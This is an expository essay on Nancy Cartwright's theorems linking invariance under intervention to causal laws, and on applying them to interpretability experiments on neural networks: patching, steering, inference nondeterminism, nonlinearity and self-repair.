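$$q_k \overset{c}{=} \sum_{j<k} a_{kj}\,q_j.$$

The letter over the equals sign marks a causal law, meaning that the two sides are equal and everything on the right is a cause of $q_k$. Cartwright assumes that some true equations are causal laws and others are not, without defining causal laws in terms of anything simpler. She then asks which test distinguishes them.

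A small system shows how the test works. An input $X$ comes from outside, and the system has three quantities of its own:

$$H_1 = X, \qquad H_2 = 2H_1, \qquad Y = H_1 + H_2.$$

Six axioms govern the causal laws.

| Axiom | In plain words | In the small system |
|---|---|---|
| A1, functional dependence | Every causal law is a true equation. | $Y$ is always exactly $H_1 + H_2$. |
| A2, anti-symmetry and irreflexivity | Nothing causes itself, and no two quantities cause each other. | $Y$ has no effect on $H_1$ or $H_2$. |
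| A3, uniqueness of coefficients | For a given set of causes, an effect has only one set of weights. | With $H_1$ and $H_2$ as the causes of $Y$, the weights are 1 and 1. |
| A4, numerical transitivity | Replacing a cause in a law by that cause's own causes gives another law. | Replacing $H_2$ by $2H_1$ gives the law $Y = 3H_1$. |
| A5, consistency | Such replacements can bring any two laws for the same effect into the same form. | $Y = H_1 + H_2$ turns into $Y = 3H_1$. |
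| A6, generalized Reichenbach principle | Every true equation between quantities follows from the causal laws. | $Y = 1.5H_2$ is true because of the laws for $H_2$ and $Y$. |

Determinism comes from A1 and from the form of the laws, which have no error term. Linearity comes from the definition rather than from an axiom, since every law is a weighted sum. A2 bans loops between pairs, and A4 extends the ban to longer loops. If A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, then substitution makes A both a cause and an effect of C, which A2 forbids.

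A6 is the most demanding of the six because it rules out coincidences. Cartwright points out in *Causation* (2004) that under A6, two quantities can follow the same trend over time only if causal laws account for the match.

### Four true equations and two interventions

Let $X = 1$, so that $H_1 = 1$, $H_2 = 2$ and $Y = 3$. Besides the law $Y = H_1 + H_2$, these equations are true:

$$Y = 3H_1, \qquad Y = 1.5H_2, \qquad Y = 2H_1 + 0.5H_2.$$

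They are also true for every other input, because $H_2$ is always twice $H_1$. In fact, $Y = (3 - 2b)H_1 + bH_2$ holds for any number $b$, so we could not work out which $b$ is right from ordinary runs, however much data we collected. Cartwright makes this point for linear systems in general in *In Praise of The Representation Theorem* (2008). Even when we know the causal order of the variables, many different sets of laws could underlie the same true equations, and invariance under intervention picks out the right set.

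If we intervene by overwriting $H_2$ with 0 and leave everything else alone, we get $Y = 1 + 0 = 1$. If we overwrite $H_1$ with 5 instead, $H_2$ becomes 10 and $Y$ becomes 15.

| Equation | Value it gives for $Y$ when $H_2$ is set to 0 (actual value 1) | Value it gives for $Y$ when $H_1$ is set to 5 (actual value 15) |
|---|---|---|
| $Y = H_1 + H_2$ | 1 | 15 |
| $Y = 2H_1 + 0.5H_2$ | 2 | 15 |
| $Y = 1.5H_2$ | 0 | 15 |
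| $Y = 3H_1$ | 3 | 15 |

Setting $H_2$ to 0 refutes $Y = 1.5H_2$ and $Y = 2H_1 + 0.5H_2$. But $Y = 2H_1 + 0.5H_2$ still predicts $Y$ correctly under every intervention on $H_1$ alone. If we set $H_1$ to $h$, then $H_2$ becomes $2h$ and $Y$ becomes $3h$, and the formula $Y = (3-2b)H_1 + bH_2$ gives $(3-2b)h + 2bh = 3h$ for any $b$. A researcher who overwrote only $H_1$ would see every test succeed and could still believe that $H_2$ has half its real weight. The theorem therefore requires invariance under interventions on all the variables on the right-hand side.

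The equation $Y = 3H_1$ is also wrong when $H_2$ is 0, yet it is causally correct. It gives the total effect of $H_1$, including the part that goes through $H_2$. Because $H_2$ is not on its right-hand side, the test does not require the equation to hold when $H_2$ is changed. Writing it as $Y = 3H_1 + 0 \cdot H_2$ would add the claim that $H_2$ makes no difference once $H_1$ is fixed, and the equation would then fail the test.

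### The theorem and its easy half

Cartwright represents an intervention on a quantity $q$ by replacing the original system with a "test system". The test system adds a law that sets $q$ to some value in its range. It omits the old laws for $q$ and any law that describes an influence passing through $q$ from $q$'s causes. For example, the test system for $H_2$ omits both $H_2 = 2H_1$ and $Y = 3H_1$. An equation is invariant in $q$ if it is true in every test system for $q$, whatever value $q$ is set to.

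By Theorem 1, any equation that is true in the original system is causally correct if and only if it is invariant in each variable on its right-hand side, whether we set those variables one at a time or several together.

The proof that a correct equation is invariant is short. Suppose the equation is a causal law for $Y$ with $H_1$ on the right. The test system for $H_1$ omits the laws for $H_1$, but this equation is a law for $Y$. The system also omits the laws we get by replacing $H_1$ with its causes, but Cartwright argues that $H_1$ no longer appears in those laws, and it does appear in this equation. So the equation remains in the test system. As Cartwright says, the proof depends on how she defines an intervention.

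This half has a gap when a variable acts along two routes. Suppose we list $X$ as a fourth quantity, with $H_1 = X$ as one of the laws. A4 then lets us replace $H_1$ by $X$ on the direct route to $Y$ and keep $H_1$ on the route through $H_2$, which gives $Y = X + 2H_1$. Replacing it only on the route through $H_2$ gives $Y = 2X + H_1$. If we set $H_1$ to 5 while $X$ stays at 1, $Y$ is 15, but the two equations give 11 and 7. A3 excludes the system because $Y$ has two sets of weights for the same causes. If we read the axioms strictly, they exclude nearly every system in which a variable with a listed cause acts along two routes.

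We can fix this by letting each coefficient stand for its variable's effect along paths that avoid the other variables in the equation. When $X$ and $H_1$ are both available, the correct equation is then $Y = 3H_1$, which gives $X$ a weight of zero and is invariant.

### From invariance to correctness

A tester needs the other half because it infers a causal law from a passed test. Suppose that an equation $F$, with effect $x_e$ on the left and variables $x_i$ on the right, is true and invariant but not a causal law. Then either some $x_i$ does not cause $x_e$, or it has the wrong coefficient. Cartwright derives a contradiction as follows.

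1. By A6, $F$ follows from the causal laws, so it is a linear combination of some of them.
2. Since $F$ is invariant, it must also follow from the laws of every test system for its right-hand variables. A test system adds just one law, which sets $x_i$ to some value. That value differs between test systems, so the added law cannot be what makes $F$ true in all of them. $F$ must therefore follow from original laws that themselves survive all the interventions.
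3. None of these surviving laws has an $x_i$ on the left, because intervening on $x_i$ removes the laws for $x_i$.
4. It remains to show that no combination of laws with the $x_i$ only on the right can yield $F$. This part is an induction on the number of extra variables in the derivation, meaning variables other than $x_e$ and the $x_i$.

The induction starts with no extra variables, so every law in the combination has $x_e$ on the left and some of the $x_i$ on the right. The combination must contain more than one law, because $F$ is not a law. If there are two, then by A5 we can turn them into the same form by replacing causes with their causes, so some variable in one law must cause a variable in the other. The law that results from this replacement fails when we intervene on the replaced variable.

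This happens in the small system. The false equation $Y = 2H_1 + 0.5H_2$ is the average of $Y = H_1 + H_2$ and $Y = 3H_1$, which are both causal laws. But $Y = 3H_1$ holds only because $H_2 = 2H_1$, so when we overwrite $H_2$, $Y = 3H_1$ stops holding and so does the average.

For the inductive step, suppose that $F$ has no derivation with $n$ extra variables and that someone offers one with $n + 1$. Among the extra variables that occur as causes, at least one, $z'$, causes none of the other extra variables, since otherwise there would be a causal loop, which A2 forbids. $F$ does not contain $z'$, so at least two laws in the derivation must contain it, one to introduce it and another to cancel it. Both are laws for $x_e$, because $z'$ causes no other extra variable and no $x_i$ can be on the left.

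If $z'$ has the same coefficient in both laws, the derivation does not need it. If the coefficients differ, part of the influence of $z'$ must run through one of the $x_i$, and one of the laws contains the causes of that $x_i$ in its place. Intervening on that $x_i$ makes this law fail. So a derivation that needs its extra variables must include a law for at least one of them.

We can remove that variable, $z$, by replacing it with its direct causes wherever it occurs, discarding the laws for $z$, and adding the laws that connect its causes. This gives a derivation of $F$ with only $n$ extra variables, which we assumed to be impossible.

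Cartwright cites the ban on loops when she picks out $z'$, but she does not mention the uniqueness of coefficients, which the proof needs in two places. Without it, two different laws for $x_e$ could have exactly the same causes, so the argument for the case with no extra variables would fail. And in the inductive step, a difference in the coefficients of $z'$ would no longer imply that part of its influence runs through an $x_i$.

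### Replacing a law and varying a value

Overwriting an activation replaces the law for that activation. Cartwright also considers a second sense of "intervention", in which all the laws stay as they are and only the values fed into them change. This requires what she calls an epistemically convenient system, where every quantity has one outside cause of its own:

$$q_1 = u_1, \qquad q_2 = a_{21}q_1 + u_2, \qquad q_3 = a_{31}q_1 + a_{32}q_2 + u_3, \qquad \ldots$$

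The outside causes $u_j$ must be free to take any combination of values. An intervention on $q_2$ is then a comparison between two situations that differ in $u_2$ and in no other outside cause.

Invariance is useless as a test for this kind of intervention. The laws are the same in both situations, so every equation that follows from them stays true, causal or not. Suppose that $C$ is a common cause of $A$ and $B$, while $A$ and $B$ have no effect on each other:

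$$C = u_C, \qquad A = C + u_A, \qquad B = 2C + u_B.$$

Rearranging gives $B = 2A + u_B - 2u_A$, which has $A$ in the place of a cause and holds whatever values the outside causes take. But replacing the law for $A$ shows that $A$ does not cause $B$. If $C = 1$ and $u_A = u_B = 0$, then $A = 1$ and $B = 2$. When we overwrite $A$ with 10, $B$ stays at 2, but the equation gives 20.

Steering a network does not change its laws, so it is like varying $u_2$ in $H_2 = 2H_1 + u_2$. A steering experiment can therefore support a causal claim, but only if the researcher compares the size of the change in the output with the size the hypothesis predicts, rather than just checking that some equation still holds afterwards.

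Cartwright admits she does not know how to tell, in a real experiment, whether a treatment has changed a law or worked through an outside cause. She writes that the distinction is clear on paper but may not fit the empirical world. A clinical researcher who gives patients a drug may face that difficulty, but someone editing activations mostly does not, because the code shows whether a line overwrites a number or adds to it.

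### Predicting differences

When the laws stay fixed, Cartwright replaces invariance with the correct prediction of differences, an idea she credits to Woodward. The hypothesis may now leave out some causes, as long as it gives the right weights to those it names. It has the form of a regression equation,

$$x_k = \sum_j a_{kj}x_j + \Psi_k,$$

where the remainder $\Psi_k$ is uncorrelated with each $x_j$. Such an equation is correct if there is a true causal law with the same weights on the named causes, and if the named causes do not affect any of the causes that the law adds.

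If each quantity in the small system has its own outside cause, then $H_1 = u_1$, $H_2 = 2H_1 + u_2$ and $Y = H_1 + H_2 + u_3$. Substituting for $H_2$ in the last equation gives the causal law $Y = 3H_1 + u_2 + u_3$. The equation $Y = 3H_1 + \Psi$ is correct even though it omits $H_2$, because the weight on $H_1$ already includes its effect through $H_2$.

Write $\Delta_J q$ for the change in a quantity $q$ when the outside cause of $q_J$ increases by some amount and all other outside causes stay the same. By Theorem 2a, the regression equation for $q_k$ is causally correct if and only if

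$$\Delta_J q_k = \sum_j a_{kj}\,\Delta_J q_j$$

for every variable $q_J$ on its right-hand side and every size of increase.

The proof works backwards through the causal order and also shows how to measure the weights. We start with the right-hand variable that comes last in that order, here $H_2$. Raising $u_2$ by 1 raises $H_2$ by 1 and does not change $H_1$. $Y$ also rises by 1, so the weight on $H_2$ must be 1, which already rules out the equation with 0.5. Next we raise $u_1$ by 1. $H_1$ rises by 1, $H_2$ by 2 and $Y$ by 3. Since $H_2$ accounts for 2 of the 3, the weight on $H_1$ is 1. The same reasoning works when we overwrite variables, so in a linear system it is enough to set them one at a time.

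Cartwright thinks that this theorem is not very helpful by itself. To say what change the hypothesis predicts in $Y$ when $u_1$ varies, we need to know how much $H_2$ will move, and so we need to know the causal relation between $H_1$ and $H_2$ already. A tester who can read off every variable after each change, as one can in a neural network, is spared this problem. For everyone else she gives two variants:

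- Theorem 2b covers equations in which no variable on the right causes another. Each weight then has to equal the change in the effect divided by the change in that variable's outside cause.
- Theorem 2c covers a whole set of hypotheses, one for each variable in the model. If together they predict every difference correctly, all of them are correct.

The difference test is valid only if every other outside cause stays fixed, including any the tester doesn't know about. In the system with the common cause $C$, suppose a tester has measured only $A$ and $B$, and that $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$ are uncorrelated and vary equally. The best-fitting equation is then $B = A + \Psi$. If $u_A$ increases by 1 and no other outside cause changes, $A$ increases by 1 and $B$ stays the same, so the equation fails, as it should. But if $u_C$ also increases by 1 at the same time, $A$ and $B$ both increase by 2,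 and the false equation predicts the change perfectly.

In Cartwright's view, this explains why people rely so heavily on manipulation. If we choose the values ourselves, they are unlikely to vary with hidden causes. But coincidences happen, and experimenter bias and placebo effects can spoil even arbitrary choices, so she regards manipulation as useful but not completely reliable. Her theorems require variation of the right kind, whatever produces it. Running a network with and without an edit comes close to this ideal, because the input and weights are the same in both runs. The remaining risk is that the edit changes more than one thing.

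Cartwright also worked out the size of the error from an edit of that sort, in an earlier paper on modularity. Suppose the outside cause $u_1$ affects $x_1$ with strength $b_1$ and also affects other variables $x_j$ with strengths $b_j$, and that these variables affect the outcome with strengths $c_1$ and $c_j$. Dividing the change in the outcome by the change in $x_1$ gives

$$c_1 + \frac{1}{b_1}\sum_{j \geq 2} b_j c_j.$$

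We want to measure $c_1$, so any effect through other routes is error. Suppose an edit moves an activation by 1 unit along the gender direction and by 0.3 along the number direction. If gender affects the output with strength 1 and number with strength 5, the experiment gives 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 for gender instead of 1. To correct this, we have to know the effect of the other routes. Cartwright points out that assuming this effect is zero is also a claim to know it.

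### The dispute with Hausman and Woodward

Cartwright's theorems support Hausman and Woodward's claim about level invariance. Yet Cartwright (2007), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, complains that their 1999 paper is confusing because it uses different senses of "intervention" and of "invariance" and sometimes switches senses without saying so. She suspects that the two had different examples of causal systems in mind. She still considers the claim true, provided that the senses of the two terms are properly matched.

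The common-cause example shows that the complaint matters, since the same equation can pass under one sense of "intervention" and fail under the other. "Intervention", "invariance" and "causally correct" each have two senses, so the question whether invariance is a sure sign of causation has eight versions, of which Cartwright answers three. Invariance under the replacement of laws is, with caveats, a sure sign that an equation is a causal law, but invariance under changes in values is not. Correctly predicting differences under changes in values is a sure sign that the stated weights are right.

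The deeper disagreement is about modularity, the condition that we can replace each law without changing the others. Theorem 1 compares the original system with test systems, so it doesn't apply if such systems are impossible. There must be a fact about what would happen in a test system, even if nobody builds one. Hausman and Woodward regard modularity as part of what causation is, but Cartwright argues that ordinary machines often lack it.

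A toaster is one of Cartwright's examples. Its lever both moves the bread rack and breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so while the toaster is working, nothing can move the rack independently of the lever. She also imagines a mechanism that works only in a vacuum, inside a case that nobody can open without disturbing every part at once. If causation required modularity, such a device would either be impossible or have parts that don't affect each other, and she finds both conclusions absurd.

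In a carburettor, the part of a car engine that mixes fuel with air, the shape of one chamber helps determine several laws. It affects how the air flows, how much petrol leaves a tube and how the pressure responds to the pistons. An engineer can change one of these laws only by redesigning the chamber, which changes the others. Cartwright adds that this is good engineering, since a separate mechanism for each law would waste space and material. She concludes that only some causal systems are modular and that invariance tests work only for those.

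Hausman argued in 1998 that the full cause of any event is very complicated because it includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, so two effects of a common cause will nearly always have some causes they do not share. In the toaster, the bolts between the lever and the rack might seem to be a helping factor that affects only the rack. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes the machine a toaster of this design, not one of the causes at work inside it. Disturbances tend to break the connection between cause and effect, but the test needs a factor that moves the effect smoothly through its range.

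The toaster is a strong counterexample to the claim that modularity holds for all causes, but a weaker objection to testing by intervention. We can learn what the lever does to the rack just by moving the lever. But if we want to know what the rack does on its own, it matters a great deal whether we are allowed to remove the bolts.

Hausman and Woodward replied in March 2004. They accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps and difficulties in their argument from modularity to the causal Markov condition, and they rebuilt it, though some of her criticisms did not persuade them. Kawalec (2013) reports in *Cartwright's Approach to Invariance under Intervention* that they also explicitly defined an arrow-breaking intervention. Such an intervention replaces a law, so their reply largely meets her complaint about the ambiguity.

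Later that year, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, argued that violations of the Markov condition also go against a common expectation about manipulable causes, that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, objected that their proof was invalid and that its premise is about how we can test for causes rather than how we use them to manipulate effects. She added that the kind of testability they want does not require the Markov condition.

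This last exchange does not undermine the invariance test itself because, as Cartwright points out, a correctly formulated test gives the right result about a causal hypothesis even when the outside causes are correlated and the Markov condition fails. But the tester must already know a good deal about causes to arrange the right variation, so she thinks invariance methods are often of little use.

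### Kawalec's objection and nonlinear systems

Cartwright defines interventions on the causal system itself, as if researchers could check nature's laws to see what the test system contains. But they have only models of the system, and several may fit the same data. Kawalec therefore redefines an intervention as a step from one set of models that fit the data to another, and requires an invariant equation to appear in every model that remains.

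With these definitions, both halves of Theorem 1 become weaker. A causally correct equation can fail to be invariant when the data do not determine which of two variables depends on the other. An equation that passes the test is guaranteed only to belong to at least one of the models that cannot be distinguished using the data.

Kawalec also doubts that researchers can confirm the assumptions behind the theorem. He takes the example of cervical cancer from the statistician David Freedman. Investigators at various times blamed tissue irritation, syphilis, herpes and chlamydia, until evidence from epidemiology, clinical practice and molecular biology pointed to certain human papillomaviruses. The earlier researchers had been studying factors correlated with the infection. Kawalec concludes that we should combine several independent kinds of evidence when we know little about the system, and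 can rely on modelling assumptions more confidently when we know a lot.

The objection is weaker for individual activations, because researchers know their equations and can replace them. It keeps most of its strength when the variable is a concept such as gender, because several hypotheses about where the network stores gender may fit the same experiments.

There seems to be no nonlinear version of Theorem 1. In 2003 Cartwright called more general systems "the next step", but her 2008 restatement of the theorem still covers only linear ones. The proof as it stands does not apply to nonlinear systems, because it treats every true equation as a linear combination of the laws. Testing is also harder, because a nonlinear effect may be different at every value, whereas in a linear system one measured change gives a weight that holds over the whole range.

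Setting variables one at a time also stops being enough. Suppose that $X$ is always 0 or 1, that $H_1$ and $H_2$ each copy $X$, and that $Y = H_1 + H_2$. Consider the false hypothesis

$$Y = H_1 + H_2 + H_1(H_1 - 1)\,H_2(H_2 - 1).$$

The extra term is zero whenever either variable is 0 or 1. If we overwrite only one of them, the other is still a copy of $X$, so the hypothesis passes whatever value we choose. But if we set both to 2, $Y$ is 4 and the hypothesis gives 8.

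The closest nonlinear results come from causal discovery, which tries to recover causal graphs from data. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) considers several environments that share the same mechanisms but differ in the distribution of the outside sources. For example, one might observe the effect of a minimum wage on employment in different regions. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (2026) reports that two such environments, in addition to the original one, are enough to identify both the causal graph and the mechanisms, for arbitrary nonlinear mechanisms. The result requires that the graph have no loops and that the function from the outside sources to the observed variables be invertible.

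These environments resemble Cartwright's changes in values more than her replacement of laws, and they work only if the sources shift in the right ways. In the small system with $H_1$, $H_2$ and $Y$, the only outside source is $X$. $H_2$ remains twice $H_1$, and $Y = 1.5H_2$ still holds, however we change the distribution of $X$. Only an intervention that makes $H_2$ differ from $2H_1$ can show that $Y = 1.5H_2$ is not a causal law.

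## Whether neural networks are linear, deterministic and acyclic

Cartwright's theorems apply only to systems that are linear, deterministic and free of causal loops. A neural network is deterministic if the researcher controls how it runs, and it has no loops if each variable has a time index. But it is not linear, so one measurement of a cause's effect is no longer enough to determine its effect everywhere.

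### Randomness in sampling and in arithmetic

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a network as a deterministic causal model, in which every activation has exactly one value for a fixed input and a fixed intervention. Randomness comes from outside this model, through the program that picks the next word and through rounding.

A language model's forward pass ends with a probability for each token (a word or word-piece), and the program that runs the model then usually draws one token at random. If *llena* has a probability of 60%, about four runs in ten continue with something else, so one text from before an edit and one from after it tell us little about the edit. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing logits, which the forward pass fixes before the draw. If they are interested in whole texts, they can make the draw a variable of its own. Qin, Du and colleagues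 (2026), in *Vosti*, treat sampling as a deterministic function of the logits $\ell_t$ and the sampler's state $u_t$:

$$y_t = s(\ell_t, u_t).$$

The sampler's initial state is then an outside cause, like the prompt, and a researcher can hold it fixed while editing an activation. McGrath and colleagues suggest treating a network's own noise sources the same way.

A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token instead of choosing at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

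The underlying cause is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but adding 0.1 to $(10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Researchers disagree somewhat about why the order varies. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) attributes it to how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines replies that a forward pass gives identical results whenever the server processes an identical batch of requests. The server's load varies, however, which changes the batch size and therefore how the GPU splits up its sums.

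Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size rather than repeats of the same run, so their data fit this second account. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation across the 12 settings was 9 percentage points for accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. When they used 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, neither varied. Some models are also sensitive to the content of the batch. *DiFR* (2025) points out that in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the other requests in the batch can affect which parts process a token.

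The effect of rounding depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or logits. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each of their test settings 50 times. Token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably and those near 0 or 1 hardly at all, although the logits varied by similar amounts throughout. This is because the softmax function turns a small change $\delta$ in a token's logit into a change of about $p(1-p)\delta$ in its probability $p$, which is $0.25\delta$ at $p = 0.5$ and about $0.01\delta$ at $p = 0.99$. The same factor scales the effect of a deliberate edit on probabilities, so an edit that changes the logits equally on two prompts can look strong on one and weak on the other.

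One remedy is to use batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They made all 1,000 of the Feynman texts identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds with them instead of 26. Qin and colleagues found gaps in the deterministic modes of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang. On the model Gemma 3 4B, one mode gave matching logits in only 5 of 384 comparisons between text generated token by token and the same text fed in all at once. A researcher who records activations from finished texts and then edits them during generation would face this mismatch. Qin and colleagues' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps outputs deterministic by controlling the shape of each computation, with 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

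Most activation experiments don't need full determinism, because they only compare two runs. Both runs need the same software, hardware, precision and batch. Researchers can easily check for numerical noise by replacing an activation with its own value, since any change in the output is then noise. A real effect should be much larger than that change.

### Loops and time

Each layer in a forward pass depends only on earlier layers, so no activation can be among its own causes. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask also stops later positions from affecting earlier ones.

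Text generation seems to break this rule. The activations in layer 10 affect which word the model writes, and that word becomes part of the input, which affects the activations in layer 10. The loop disappears when we index each variable by the step at which it occurs:

$$h_t = f(\text{prompt}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = s(h_t, u_t).$$

Here $h_t$ stands for the activations, including the logits, at step $t$. The activations at step 5 affect word 5, which affects the activations at step 6, and nothing affects an earlier step. A recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, unrolls the same way, with $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. So does an agent that acts on an environment, such as a program that edits files and reads the results. Its activations $h_t$ determine an action $a_t$, which helps determine the environment's next state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent's observation of that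 state helps determine $h_{t+1}$. Geiger and colleagues mention this "unraveling" through time as an option for cyclic systems in general.

Variables that pool many tokens can reintroduce a cycle. Suppose a researcher averages activation along a "confidence" direction over a whole answer and asks whether it affects the number of hedging words in that answer. Early confidence affects the first hedges, which affect later confidence. With two steps, $a_1$ affects $b_1$, which affects $a_2$, which affects $b_2$. If $A = a_1 + a_2$ and $B = b_1 + b_2$, then changing $a_1$ changes $B$, and changing $b_1$ changes $A$. Each pooled variable therefore causes the other, which Cartwright's axioms forbid.

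Researchers can solve this by pooling over separate stretches of text, for example confidence over the first ten tokens and hedging over the rest. A similar problem arises when they steer a model at every step of generation, because the later text reflects both the added vector and the earlier words that the vector changed. To separate these two effects, they can feed the same fixed text to the steered and unsteered models and compare the logits at each position.

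### What two nonlinear cases show

Of the three conditions, linearity is the one that neural networks don't meet. ReLU units set negative values to zero, attention multiplies the information from each word by a weight that depends on the text, and normalisation layers divide a vector by its own size. Two small equations show how this makes testing harder.

Neural networks can multiply variables, as in $Y = H_1 \cdot H_2$. In attention, $H_1$ could be the information stored at an earlier word and $H_2$ the weight on that word. Raising $H_1$ by 1 raises $Y$ by $H_2$, so an experiment can't find a single coefficient for $H_1$. The individual effects also don't sum to the joint effect. If $H_1 = 3$ and $H_2 = 2$, then $Y = 6$. Setting either variable to zero reduces $Y$ by 6, for a sum of 12, but setting both to zero also reduces $Y$ by 6.

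The opposite error can occur with $Y = \max(H_1, H_2)$. If both variables are 1, then $Y = 1$, and setting either one to zero changes nothing. Someone who zeroed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, yet zeroing both takes $Y$ to zero. Raising $H_1$ to 2 would have revealed its influence, because $Y$ then rises to 2. Woodward's definition also correctly classifies both variables as direct causes, since it lets us hold one at zero while we vary the other.

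### Effects that are linear only nearby

Most of the functions in a network look nearly linear close up. If $Y = f(H_1, H_2)$, then small changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ give

$$\Delta Y \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial H_1}\delta_1 + \frac{\partial f}{\partial H_2}\delta_2.$$

For the product at $H_1 = 3$ and $H_2 = 2$, the slopes are 2 and 3. If we raise both variables by 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.5 and the actual rise is 0.51. If we raise both by 3, it predicts 15 and the actual rise is 24. On another input, where $H_2 = 0$, the slope for $H_1$ is zero. So a measured slope applies to one input and a limited range of intervention strengths, and we have to find that range by experiment.

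*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measured linearity in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these neurons to several "doses", where +1 is the neuron's ordinary value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. Within this natural range, later components responded almost linearly. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's response range. At doses below −1, the response levelled off.

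This is encouraging for interventions that use values from real inputs. It does not support extrapolating to a steering vector several times larger than anything the network normally produces, and the experiment covered only one simple task.

### Three things called linear

Interpretability researchers use the word "linear" for three claims that are easy to confuse.

- *Linear causal equations:* every effect is a weighted sum of its causes. Only this is Cartwright's condition.
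- *Concepts encoded as directions:* the strength of a concept is $h \cdot w$ for some direction $w$. This is a claim about where the concept is, and later layers can still respond to it nonlinearly, as ReLU units do.
- *Linear alignment maps:* to compare a network with a hypothesised algorithm, researchers re-describe its activations, for example by rotating the axes, and match the new coordinates to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm may be as nonlinear as they like. Whether the map itself should be linear is a separate dispute.

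A system can also have linear equations without encoding a given concept as a direction. If $Y = h_1 + h_2$, the causal equation is linear, but no single direction separates the cases where $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the same sign from the cases where their signs differ. An accurate linear probe for gender is therefore no reason to expect that doubling an edit along the gender direction will double its effect.

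### What full access makes up for

Cartwright does not discuss neural networks, so how her theorems apply to interpretability tools has to be inferred from her definitions. On that reading, activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another input, falls under Theorem 1, and steering falls under Theorem 2. Theorem 2 requires outside causes that can vary freely, and a network meets this requirement better than most systems because code can add any number to any activation.

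Without linearity, one direction of Theorem 1 still holds, because a correct equation such as $Y = H_1 \cdot H_2$ stays true however we overwrite $H_1$ and $H_2$. Testers rely on the other direction, that an equation that passes the test is correct. This now holds only if the test covers every input and every joint setting of the equation's right-hand variables, which takes a lot of computation. An equation that gives the right $Y$ in all these cases is correct because it gives the value $Y$ would take under each of those interventions.

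Full access to the network makes such tests much easier. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know the causal model down to individual parameters, can perform long chains of interventions quickly, and can read every variable at once. They can make a large change to $H_1$ and measure its effect directly instead of extrapolating from a small one. They can also set $H_1$ and $H_2$ together, or freeze any later layer, and rerun the network on the same input.

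But access doesn't reduce the number of settings. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 144 attention heads. Switching each head on or off gives $2^{144}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, for every prompt. Experiments therefore test a sample, and Asiaee recommends stating which inputs and interventions the sample represents. If a score lies between 0 and 1, the standard bound in that paper implies that 738 random tests are enough to estimate its average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A hypothesis may still fail completely on rare prompts that barely affect the average. The average also depends on how severe the interventions are. Swapping each of a hypothesis's variables with 10% probability is a much milder test than swapping each with 50% probability.

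Researchers with access to a network's internals must also decide which variables to test, because an equation can correctly describe how one group of units affects another without showing what either group represents.

### Self-repair

The case of $Y = \max(H_1, H_2)$ has a rough counterpart in real language models, called self-repair. When researchers remove a component, later components often compensate for it.

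In 2023 McGrath and colleagues compared two quantities for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

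They traced the gap to two changes downstream. A later attention layer increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers (the small networks that work on one position at a time), which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation explained the most variance in downstream changes at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92%. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, which switches off units at random during training, but this model was trained without it.

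Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, and removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

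Perhaps 30% of this repair came from normalisation, which many analyses treat as if it were linear. The final normalisation step divides the vector by a factor $S$ that grows with the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too, and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

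Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.2, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.204, or −0.004. The 2% change in scale hides almost all of the head's contribution, even though no other component responds.

### Switches and counterweights

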